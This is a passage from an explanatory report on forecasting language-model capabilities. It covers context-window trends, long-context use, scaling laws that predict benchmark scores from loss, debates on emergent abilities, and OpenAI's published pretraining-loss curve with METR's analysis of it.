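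Tracing links is still harder than finding passages. According to the website Agentpedia, which cites Anthropic's own report, Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the GraphWalks search task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. On a simpler version, in which the model only has to find the points that link directly to a given one, it scored 97.5 at a million. At the same length, then, the score depended heavily on how much reasoning the task required. (Larger graphs also take more steps to search, so some of the fall between 256,000 and a million tokens comes from harder problems.)

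OpenAI published no long-input scores for Claude or Gemini alongside its own. The evidence for autumn 2026 is therefore strong for one model on one kind of retrieval, and weaker for reasoning over all the text in a full context window.

### Have the trends continued?

Epoch AI estimates that context windows grow about thirtyfold a year, with a 90 percent interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. From 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025, it took those whose windows were among the ten longest at release and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length.

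Much of the growth in context windows came early. The longest window in the data grew about 60-fold, from 32,000 tokens in June 2023 to 2 million in May 2024. Over the next eleven months it grew only fivefold, to the 10 million tokens of Llama 4 Scout. That window was hardly usable, since Epoch AI estimates that Scout's accuracy fell below 80 percent at just 464 tokens.

Since then the leading developers have mostly kept their context windows near a million tokens. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had windows of that size in April 2025. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both give a million, and *Technical Specifications of Claude Fable 5.1*, a page by the reseller CometAPI, lists the same for Anthropic's September model. If windows had grown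 thirtyfold a year from a million tokens in April 2025, they would have passed 100 million by September 2026. Even at tenfold a year, they would have reached about 26 million.

Epoch AI found that effective length, the input length at which the top models were 80 percent accurate on two benchmarks, rose more than 250-fold in the nine months up to June 2025. The benchmarks were the easiest version of MRCR, which has two similar passages, and Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of stories. For each model, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length on each benchmark, found where each line crossed 80 percent, and averaged the two lengths.

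With a threshold like this, a modest gain in accuracy can produce a large gain in effective length. Suppose a model scores 85 percent at 10,000 tokens and loses 5 points with every tenfold increase in length, so that it falls to 80 percent at 100,000 tokens. A new model that scores 5 points higher at every length would fall to 80 percent at a million tokens. With these invented numbers, a 12-point increase in accuracy would increase effective length about 250-fold.

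The estimates are also noisy. Epoch AI's table has two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same March 2025 version date, but with effective lengths of about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens. The best model's estimated effective length rose from 6,855 tokens in September 2024 to 876,930 in June 2025, which is a 128-fold rise rather than a 250-fold one. Without the June 2025 model, the rise is only about 21-fold. Fiction.liveBench had no inputs over 192,000 tokens, so the highest figure also depends on extrapolation. Epoch AI acknowledges the problem and gives an interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold for the annual rate.

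Effective length kept rising after June 2025. The model with the highest score on Epoch AI's measure then passed 80 percent on eight-passage MRCR only at 8,000 tokens. GPT-6 Astra easily passes 80 percent at 512,000 tokens and above, so effective length has grown at least 64-fold in fifteen months. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figures are for a later version of the test. Effective length on this task is now nearly as long as the context window, so it can't grow much more until developers offer longer windows. It grew rapidly until now partly because it started well below the window's length.

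### Could a long input replace learning on the job?

A better argument for expecting a large jump, independent of these trends, is that a long context could let models learn on the job. An employee is often more useful after six months than in the first week. Their general intelligence hasn't changed, but they've learned where things are, what the customers want and what went wrong last time. Language models don't normally keep acquiring knowledge like this after release, an ability researchers call continual learning. If the whole record of the work fitted in the context window, the model could refer to it for every new task, and perhaps become more useful in the way an employee does.

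Epoch AI's essay on long context makes this argument and estimates how much text is involved. A person might read 30,000 tokens in a working day and think another 60,000, for a total of roughly 100,000. A million-token window would hold about ten working days. The essay suggests that a model could use idle time to review the record, connect new information with old, and store the result in a more useful form than a plain transcript.

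Long context windows could also help in the reinforcement learning stage. One attempt at a project that takes weeks can produce far more text than a current window holds, and successful attempts may be rare. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the chance of getting at least one success to learn from is about 10 percent with a hundred attempts and about 95 percent with three thousand. Developers would therefore need to run many long attempts, and they might use other models with long windows to check the results. This training could also make models better at using long inputs.

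This argument avoids the main weakness of the loss-based one. Distant context hardly changes the average loss, and extra worked examples soon stop helping, but the details of a particular job aren't in the weights. CL-bench supports that last point, since models could do almost none of its tasks without the context.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that models mainly need longer contexts. The models that failed most CL-bench tasks had plenty of unused space in their context windows. Epoch AI makes a similar point about Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business. Some models went off course and lost large sums long before their windows were full. Users also noticed that models in long conversations could dwell on earlier mistakes, so it was often better to start a new conversation. These results are from 2025, and newer models are much better at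 retrieval. But learning a job also requires working out which parts of the record matter and when an old lesson no longer applies, and tests like MRCR don't measure that.

### The cost of very long inputs

Reading 40 million tokens takes a model with a width of 10,000 about 1,400 times as much compute as reading one million, according to the compute formula in the previous section. The computer also has to keep intermediate results for every token in fast memory while the model works. Designs that skip most of the comparisons between tokens use less compute, but they may miss a distant detail that matters.

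At OpenAI's standard rate of $10 per million input tokens, filling GPT-6 Astra's input once costs about $9. An agent that reread all of it at each of 200 steps would cost about $1,800. In practice, providers store the work done on earlier text and charge a separate rate for reusing it. According to AI Central's *The million token models*, OpenAI doubled GPT-5.4's input token price once a request passed 272,000 tokens, while Google charged a flat rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind held back a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token window because it was too expensive to run. Cost is therefore at least part of why windows stopped growing.

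If one attempt at a task takes three weeks, researchers wait three weeks to find out whether a new training method works. More hardware lets them run more experiments side by side, but they often need one result before they can design the next experiment. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI whom Epoch AI quotes, considers this delay the strongest reason to expect slow progress.

### Long records are scarce

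Long documents are scarce, and records of long projects are scarcer because people publish their results without a record of the work behind them. A scientific paper leaves out most of the failed experiments, the arguments over what to try next and the delays from faulty equipment. A model that learns only from finished papers may learn what good research looks like without learning how to carry out a six-month project.

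Companies could pay people to record their work, or buy private project histories, but both are slow and raise privacy concerns. How much this would delay progress is very uncertain, because nobody knows how many long records a model needs or how well skills from short tasks carry over to long ones.

The shortage of long natural documents may not be decisive, for two reasons. First, GPT-6 Astra retrieves passages almost perfectly from inputs far longer than nearly any natural document, so at least some skills carry over from shorter texts or come from artificial data. Second, models produce their own long records as they work during reinforcement learning. Developers can also generate the tasks, as Moonshot AI did when it used language models to create tools and tasks for training Kimi K2. This training works best where a program can quickly check the outcome. Good tests can check a software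 project within minutes, but it may take months to learn whether a research strategy worked.

### Working outside the window

People keep track of six months of work by writing notes, filing documents and looking things up, rather than by remembering it all. Developers already give models similar aids. Retrieval software searches a large store of text and puts only the relevant passages in the prompt. Compaction replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. Agents can also write notes to files and read them later.

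*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026), a position paper with no new experiments, treats all of this as a separate kind of investment, alongside training and test-time compute. It distinguishes four ways in which a model can end up without the information it needs. Suppose a programmer once fixed a bug in an odd way for a good reason, and a model must now change that code. Perhaps nobody recorded the reason, a summary left it out, a search didn't return it, or the model overlooked it in the prompt. A longer window helps with the second and third problems by making summaries and searches less necessary. It doesn't help if nobody recorded the reason, and it may make the model more likely to overlook a reason that is in the prompt.

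Retrieval can also substitute for some training. Qiu cites experiments by Shao and colleagues in which performance kept improving as the searchable store grew. With the same training compute, a small model with retrieval sometimes beat a larger one without it. The store can be far larger than any context window, and adding to it doesn't proportionally increase the compute needed for each request.

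The leading developers seem to be moving in this direction. OpenAI's coding tool Codex used to rely on repeated summaries when a session outgrew the context window, and each summary could lose why an earlier fix had failed. With GPT-6 Astra, Codex can keep notes from one window to the next and search the full text of earlier windows. A model with a window of about a million tokens can therefore work on a project whose record is many times longer.

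This kind of software can greatly affect a model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a model has to work out how unfamiliar environments behave. According to the programmer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the benchmark's default software, at a cost of $26,000. It scored 99.9 percent, for $19,000, with OpenAI software that carries the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long sessions. The runs don't separate the effect of keeping the reasoning from that of the compaction. Both used the same model, so a forecast based on its training tokens or the size of its context window would have given the same score for both.

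## Predicting benchmark scores from pretraining loss

To turn a loss forecast into a capability forecast, researchers have to predict what a model with that loss can do. They usually try to predict its benchmark scores, and have two main ways of doing so.

The two-stage method first predicts a model's loss from its size and training tokens, using the kind of formula described earlier, and then predicts accuracy from the loss. The second stage normally uses an S-shaped curve. A model with a high loss is mostly guessing, so its accuracy stays near chance. As the loss falls, accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off near 100 percent. The direct method instead fits a curve from training compute straight to accuracy.

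### What a small error in loss does to accuracy

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted this curve for HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.99 - \frac{0.73}{1+e^{-12.74\,(L-0.77)}}$$

L is the task loss, which is the loss on the text of the correct answer, in bits per byte. Suppose a forecaster predicts a loss that is 0.02 too low:

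| Part of the curve | True loss | Predicted loss | True accuracy | Predicted accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, near chance | 1.10 | 1.08 | 27.1 percent | 27.4 percent | 0.3 points |
| Steep | 0.77 | 0.75 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 4.6 |
| Flat, near the top | 0.52 | 0.50 | 96.1 | 96.7 | 0.6 |

In the middle row, an error of less than 3 percent in the loss produces an error of nearly 5 points in accuracy. Rounding the formulas' constants can also shift the forecast by several points. With the published constants, which have two decimal places, the predicted HellaSwag score for one model is about 86 percent, but Bhagia and colleagues' unrounded forecast was 82.5 percent.

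The flat part at the bottom is also a problem, because if every small model scores near chance, their results don't show where the climb begins. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tried the two-stage method in this situation, and the forecast stayed at almost zero while the real models improved, leaving an error of 16 to 24 points. Scores from stronger models would show where the curve rises, but nobody has those when the goal is to forecast the strongest model yet.

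### A test of the two-stage method

Bhagia and colleagues trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on 1 to 10 times the Chinchilla-recommended number of tokens. They used these models to predict the benchmark scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. Training all 16 small models took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the two large ones. The 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much compute as the largest of the 16.

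| Benchmark | Subject | Predicted score, 13B | Actual score, 13B | Error, 7B | Error, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 51.3 | 51.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | Practical tasks with objects | 82.1 | 83.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 59.9 | 61.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday scenes | 85.3 | 83.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General knowledge | 77.6 | 74.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
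| OpenBookQA | Basic science | 44.9 | 48.6 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 77.2 | 87.2 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 52.7 | 63.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks and off by an average of 6.9 points on the rest. On the two ARC benchmarks, both stages made the accuracy forecasts too low. The first stage overestimated the loss, and the second underestimated the accuracy even when given the correct loss.

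The predicted difference between the two large models was more accurate than the predicted scores. On ARC-Challenge, the forecast had the larger model ahead by 1.2 points, and it was actually ahead by 1.9. On all eight benchmarks, the predicted difference was within about 2 points of the real one. The two models are fairly similar, though, so the difference was easier to predict.

Bhagia and colleagues left two other benchmarks, BoolQ and Winogrande, out of their forecasts because the small models didn't improve steadily on them. Among the eight they kept, those whose scores and losses varied most between saved versions of the same small model tended to be the hardest to predict, so a forecaster can get some warning before training the large model. Reducing the small models' compute from 3.2 percent to 0.1 percent of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute raised the error on MMLU from 1.3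 percent of the score to about 12 percent.

The better choice of loss can depend on the benchmark. When Bhagia and colleagues replaced the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text, the average error fell from 5.9 to 3.0 percent of the score for the smaller target model and from 6.1 to 5.4 percent for the larger one. They still preferred the task loss because it worked better on MMLU, the benchmark they cared about most. A forecaster working with a new benchmark would have to choose a loss before seeing which works better.

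The fitted curves also predict that training the 7-billion-parameter model on 40 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion would raise its accuracy by about 2 points on HellaSwag and 3 on MMLU. This is a long extrapolation for a model that has already trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, but it suggests that a tenfold increase in text alone would improve these scores only modestly.

Task loss also requires a known correct answer. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that methods based on task loss need a closed set of answers, and that it may not track the performance people care about. There are many good ways to fix a bug or run a research project, so a low loss on one solution is weak evidence of whether a model could find another.

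### The direct method

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, proposed a simple direct formula:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants fitted to each benchmark. On multiple-choice tests, Q is accuracy rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With four options, for example, an accuracy of 62.5 percent becomes 0.5.

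The formula also produces an S-shaped curve when compute is on a logarithmic axis. With an invented α of 0.2 and a starting score of 5 percent, successive tenfold increases in compute raise the score to 15, 30, 47, 62 and 74 percent. The gain from each step grows until the middle of the curve and then shrinks.

Krajewski and colleagues at Apple ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict benchmark scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) and 5.6 points on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

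They then compared the two methods on their own models. The direct formula was off by 1.5 points on average, and two versions of the two-stage method by 4.4 and 4.7. (The 1.5 is lower than the 2.0 above, probably because this comparison covered fewer benchmarks.) They attribute the two-stage method's larger error to the second stage amplifying errors from the first.

Bhagia and colleagues had come to the opposite conclusion when they tried predicting accuracy in one step. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the one-step method did worse than the two-stage method on four of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, where the error rose from 1.3 to 5.6 percent of the score. But their one-step formula had seven constants, fitted to only 16 final scores, while Krajewski and colleagues' formula has two. Which method does better therefore depends a lot on the formula and the number of runs. Krajewski and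 colleagues also extrapolated over a much shorter distance, so their smaller errors don't show that their method would have done better on Bhagia and colleagues' task.

A version of the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. This version is more useful for a forecast about training text, because a large model trained briefly and a small one trained for a long time can use the same amount of compute.

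Forecasting also worked for GPT-4, a leading model of its time. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted the model's average log pass rate on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the overall trend was smooth.

### How many benchmarks are predictable?

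Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, were much more pessimistic. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked whether performance followed a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy, or showed no trend.

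The text used to measure loss could also reverse a comparison between models. Some models were trained on C4, a collection of web text, and others on RedPajama, a mixed collection. Both groups were tested on CoQA, which involves answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models seemed to improve sooner when loss was measured on computer code, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

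Lourie and colleagues also compared results on ten tasks that appeared in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies used different model designs and question wording, and one offered fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. At least some irregular results therefore come from the experimental setup and might disappear with a wider range of models.

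Several differences explain why Lourie and Krajewski reach such different verdicts:

- Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if it fitted a straight line in the transformed loss. Krajewski and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve in compute, which can describe some of the sudden rises that Lourie and colleagues counted as failures.
- Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks. The 46 tasks included many from BIG-Bench, a varied collection that Krajewski and colleagues themselves give as an example of tests where progress can look like a step.
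- Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and recipe the same within each fit. Lourie and colleagues looked at what happens when these change.
- Krajewski and colleagues left runs out of the fit if they scored less than 5 points above chance, because the results were too noisy.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues say that reliable forecasts need a fixed data mixture and models above a certain scale, which varies by task. These conditions are reasonable for a company planning its next model but harder to meet for someone forecasting general intelligence, who mostly wants to know about tasks that current models can't do yet. For those tasks, the only runs available may be the ones Krajewski and colleagues would exclude.

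### Why wrong answers matter

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions may not rise smoothly even when the loss on the correct answer falls smoothly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace this to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong answers.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4. If each of three wrong answers gets 0.2, the correct one is the model's top choice, and the model scores a point. If one wrong answer gets the remaining 0.6, the model scores nothing. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

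A model with lower loss can therefore get a lower score. Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 0.30 to the correct answer and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 to the wrong ones, so it answers correctly. A larger model assigns 0.40 to the correct answer, 0.55 to one wrong answer, and the remaining 0.05 to the other two. Its loss on the correct answer is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this reduces predictability, using five families of models and many multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the model's score correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, when they scored models by the log-probability of the correct answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 percent of questions. When they divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for all the options, that share fell to about 40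 percent. It fell further when they scored only whether the answer was right.

These effects don't simply average out over many questions, because when probability moves from one wrong answer to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct answer. The Brier score is a finer measure, the squared error in the probabilities of all the options, but it was almost as hard to predict as accuracy because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

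In principle, a forecaster could predict the probability of every option. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers tend to rise together as compute increases, which gives some hope that this could work. But for a given probability of the correct answer, the probabilities of wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. When Bhagia and colleagues included the wrong answers in their task loss, the prediction error on MMLU for the smaller target model rose from 1.3 to 18.3 percent of the score. The explanation is convincing, but it hasn't yet led to a reliably better forecasting method.

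### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that language models seemed to gain some abilities abruptly as they grew. According to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea in several sciences, they called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Performance typically stayed at chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose well above it. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks as cases of emergence. If such jumps are real and common, nobody can forecast them by extending a curve from smaller models.

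Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rules. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and scores a point only if every token is right. If the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right, steady improvement looks like this:

| Chance of a wrong token | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | less than 0.01 percent |
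| 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 36 |
| 2.5 | 60 |
| 1.25 | 78 |

The error rate halves at every step, but on a chart, the final scores would stay near zero for the first two models and then rise rapidly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which an underlying skill grows smoothly with scale but the benchmark records only whether it exceeds a threshold. The score can then jump from 0 to 1 with no jump in the skill. When the researchers replotted reported cases with continuous measures, most of the curves were smooth. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

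*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Lu and colleagues that attributes emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. On this view, a large model may seem to have gained a new skill when it has only become better at using the examples in its prompt. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) adds that some researchers call any ability "emergent" if developers didn't explicitly train it, whether or not it appeared suddenly, so evidence for emergence in that sense doesn't show that abilities appear without warning.

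Bhagia and colleagues' experiment shows how the format of a question can create a jump in benchmark scores. Their main forecasts used a format in which the model assigns a probability to the text of each answer. In the more familiar format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, such as B. All the small models scored at chance when they had to give a letter, even on benchmarks where they did better than chance in the other format. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored at chance early in training, then improved rapidly on every benchmark after about 70,000 training steps, or roughly 290 billion tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model did the same after about 20,000 steps, or 170 billion tokens. The models had probably learned how to answer with a letter, since they are unlikely to have suddenly learned science, social skills and general knowledge at the same moment.

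Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear only once pretraining loss falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported cases of abilities appearing suddenly. Researchers have since seen sharp changes in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in how a model works.

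Forecasters can often use a smooth measure to track progress while the benchmark score is still near zero. They still have to estimate when that progress will be enough to pass the test. The all-or-nothing result also matters to someone who needs a working computer program, since one wrong token can stop it from running. A sudden rise in usefulness can therefore be real even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

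### Training data and the limits of a fitted curve

A two-stage forecast assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on a benchmark. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested when this is true, using more than 6,000 saved versions of models. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, and fitted

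$$L_{\text{task}} = K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach, one on the general text and one on the task. K and κ set the shape of the curve relating the two losses. The researchers changed one feature of training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve.

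Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. Changing the tokenizer or the model's design usually moved it only slightly, even when Mamba, a design that keeps a running summary of earlier text, replaced Llama, a transformer. Model size, training settings and context length made almost no difference. The experiments covered context lengths of only 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens, so they provide little evidence about windows of a million tokens.

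These are results for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens:

| Training data | Model | Average loss on general text | Average loss on tasks | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| C4, general web pages | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
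| Part of the Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on C4 had the same average loss on general text but very different losses on the tasks. The models trained on the Pile predicted general text best, yet did worse on the tasks than the FineWeb-Edu models. Most of the gap between the two Llama models comes from MMLU, which makes sense because educational pages resemble exam questions more than ordinary web pages do. On HellaSwag and PIQA, which are about everyday situations, the model trained on C4 had a slightly lower loss.

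In 2026, Lourie and colleagues accepted a version of this result that is more hopeful than their earlier verdict. They argue that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have equal capabilities, even if nobody can predict what those capabilities will be. When they compared two transformer designs, the results on several easy benchmarks followed a common trend. A developer can then use loss to choose the better design without forecasting any benchmark score.

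Some changes to the training data also seem to leave the relationship between loss and benchmark scores unchanged. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of getting more training out of a limited supply of text. Runs of every kind and size fell on one curve linking loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks, though an average can hide differences between tasks.

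Changing the mixture of sources may be enough to require one. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models that differed only in the proportions of their text sources. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on HellaSwag and on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks. In a more extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues found that models trained on C4 alone followed the usual trends on general questions but stayed near chance on code and mathematics.

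A curve fitted to one laboratory's models therefore predicts the scores of another's poorly. Laboratories train on different, mostly secret, mixtures of text. Even if they all measured loss on the same public text, equal losses wouldn't imply equal scores. The same problem arises when one laboratory changes its data between models, as developers often do to improve them. Training after pretraining can widen the differences in scores.

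Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how well curves that predict accuracy from loss transfer to new models. They fitted S-shaped curves to one group of models and then used each new model's true loss as the input, so all the error came from converting loss to accuracy. The errors were about four times as large on other model families as on the original models retrained with a different random seed.

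Hu and colleagues got better results by using more information than the average loss. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is better at predicting code and the other at predicting news. They trained a small neural network to predict a model's benchmark scores from its earlier scores and the probabilities it assigned to 256,000 individual words. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the S-shaped curves. However, it needed the benchmark scores from the first fifth of each training run, so it can't forecast the scores of a model whose training hasn't started.

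## Capability gains that pretraining loss does not show

Developers measure pretraining loss before reinforcement learning, and before anyone decides how long the model may work on a task. Two products built from the same pretrained model therefore have the same pretraining loss, even if one is far more capable.

### How a model improves while its loss stays the same

During reinforcement learning, a model might write many solutions to a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check. Suppose one in twenty is right. The training program rewards the correct attempts by adjusting the weights to make their steps more likely. After many rounds on different problems, the model might solve similar problems half the time. It may have learned few new facts, but it now reliably does things it used to do only occasionally, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working.

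The ability to notice and correct mistakes matters most on long tasks. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 98 percent of the time finishes about 36 percent of tasks without a mistake. If it learns to correct nine in ten of its mistakes, it finishes about 90 percent of tasks with no uncorrected mistakes.

Test-time compute raises performance without changing the weights. A model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each extra token gives it another round of computation and a written result to build on. The model can also attempt the same problem several times. If one attempt in ten succeeds and a program can recognise a correct answer, 20 attempts give an 88 percent chance of at least one success.

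The two sources of gain work together, because reinforcement learning teaches models to use long chains of thought well. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI saw the first results that made it confident it could scale up this training in mid-2023. OpenAI also trained o3 to work out when and how to use tools.

A chain of thought wouldn't lower the pretraining loss, even if developers measured that loss afterwards, because the model has to give its probabilities for each next token immediately. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity.

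### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, together with that of an unreleased model. OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code. Private code makes a good test because it is unlikely to have ended up in the training text. In remarks quoted in the notes *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff called it their best held-back text and joked that "a model is its monorepo loss". (A monorepo is a single store for a company's code.)

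The first two figures here come from overfeed.news and the rest from 机器之心:

| Base model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in that time, so nearly all of the progress must have come from training after pretraining and from longer reasoning. The loss started falling again with GPT-5.3.

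Pachocki nevertheless treats loss as a guide to intelligence. He links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. He also thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

It's hard to know how far to trust these thresholds. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The model that produced the mathematics had presumably also had a lot of reinforcement learning, so a different model with a loss of 0.76 might not have produced it.

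### Why did the loss start falling faster?

Two days later, METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published the two-line fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham mentioned earlier. In it, loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The three researchers left out the unreleased model.

The ratio of about seven depends on how the trend is fitted. METR gives a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The data include only 13 models, at least seven of which came out before the break, so at most six determine the steeper slope.

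The reason the loss began falling faster matters a lot to a forecaster. From 0.732, the loss would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, but in nearly a year and a half at the old one.

Some of the curve's shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts it explains the pattern. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for that. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.859 per old token. An improvement of 0.045, or about two years of progress at the earlier rate, would then not appear on the chart. The tokenizer change could make the flat part of the curve look too flat, but it couldn't cause the fall in 2026.

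The choice of training text could improve capability in ways that pretraining loss does not show. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous decisions that may still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share in 2026, the loss on OpenAI's own code would fall by more than the loss on other text.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026) offers another explanation that requires no acceleration in research. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could apply the accumulated improvements and then use its spare computing power for several larger runs in quick succession. gw considers this the default explanation and thinks METR should have included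 it.

The published losses are consistent with two explanations for the steep slope. If gw is right, OpenAI is catching up on a backlog, and the slope will flatten when the backlog is used up. If research itself has sped up, perhaps because AI now does more of it, the slope could last or get steeper.

More data could help to decide whether larger runs or better methods explain the break. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute. The newer models would lie further along the same curve as the older ones if larger runs explain the break, but would have a lower loss at the same compute if better methods do. Losses on other kinds of text, corrected for the tokenizer, would show how much of the fall is specific to OpenAI's code.

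METR finds no matching break in its own capability index or in Epoch AI's, although lower loss should make models more capable. Techkoll describes a research note of 5 December in which three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, propose that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores when the loss barely changes.

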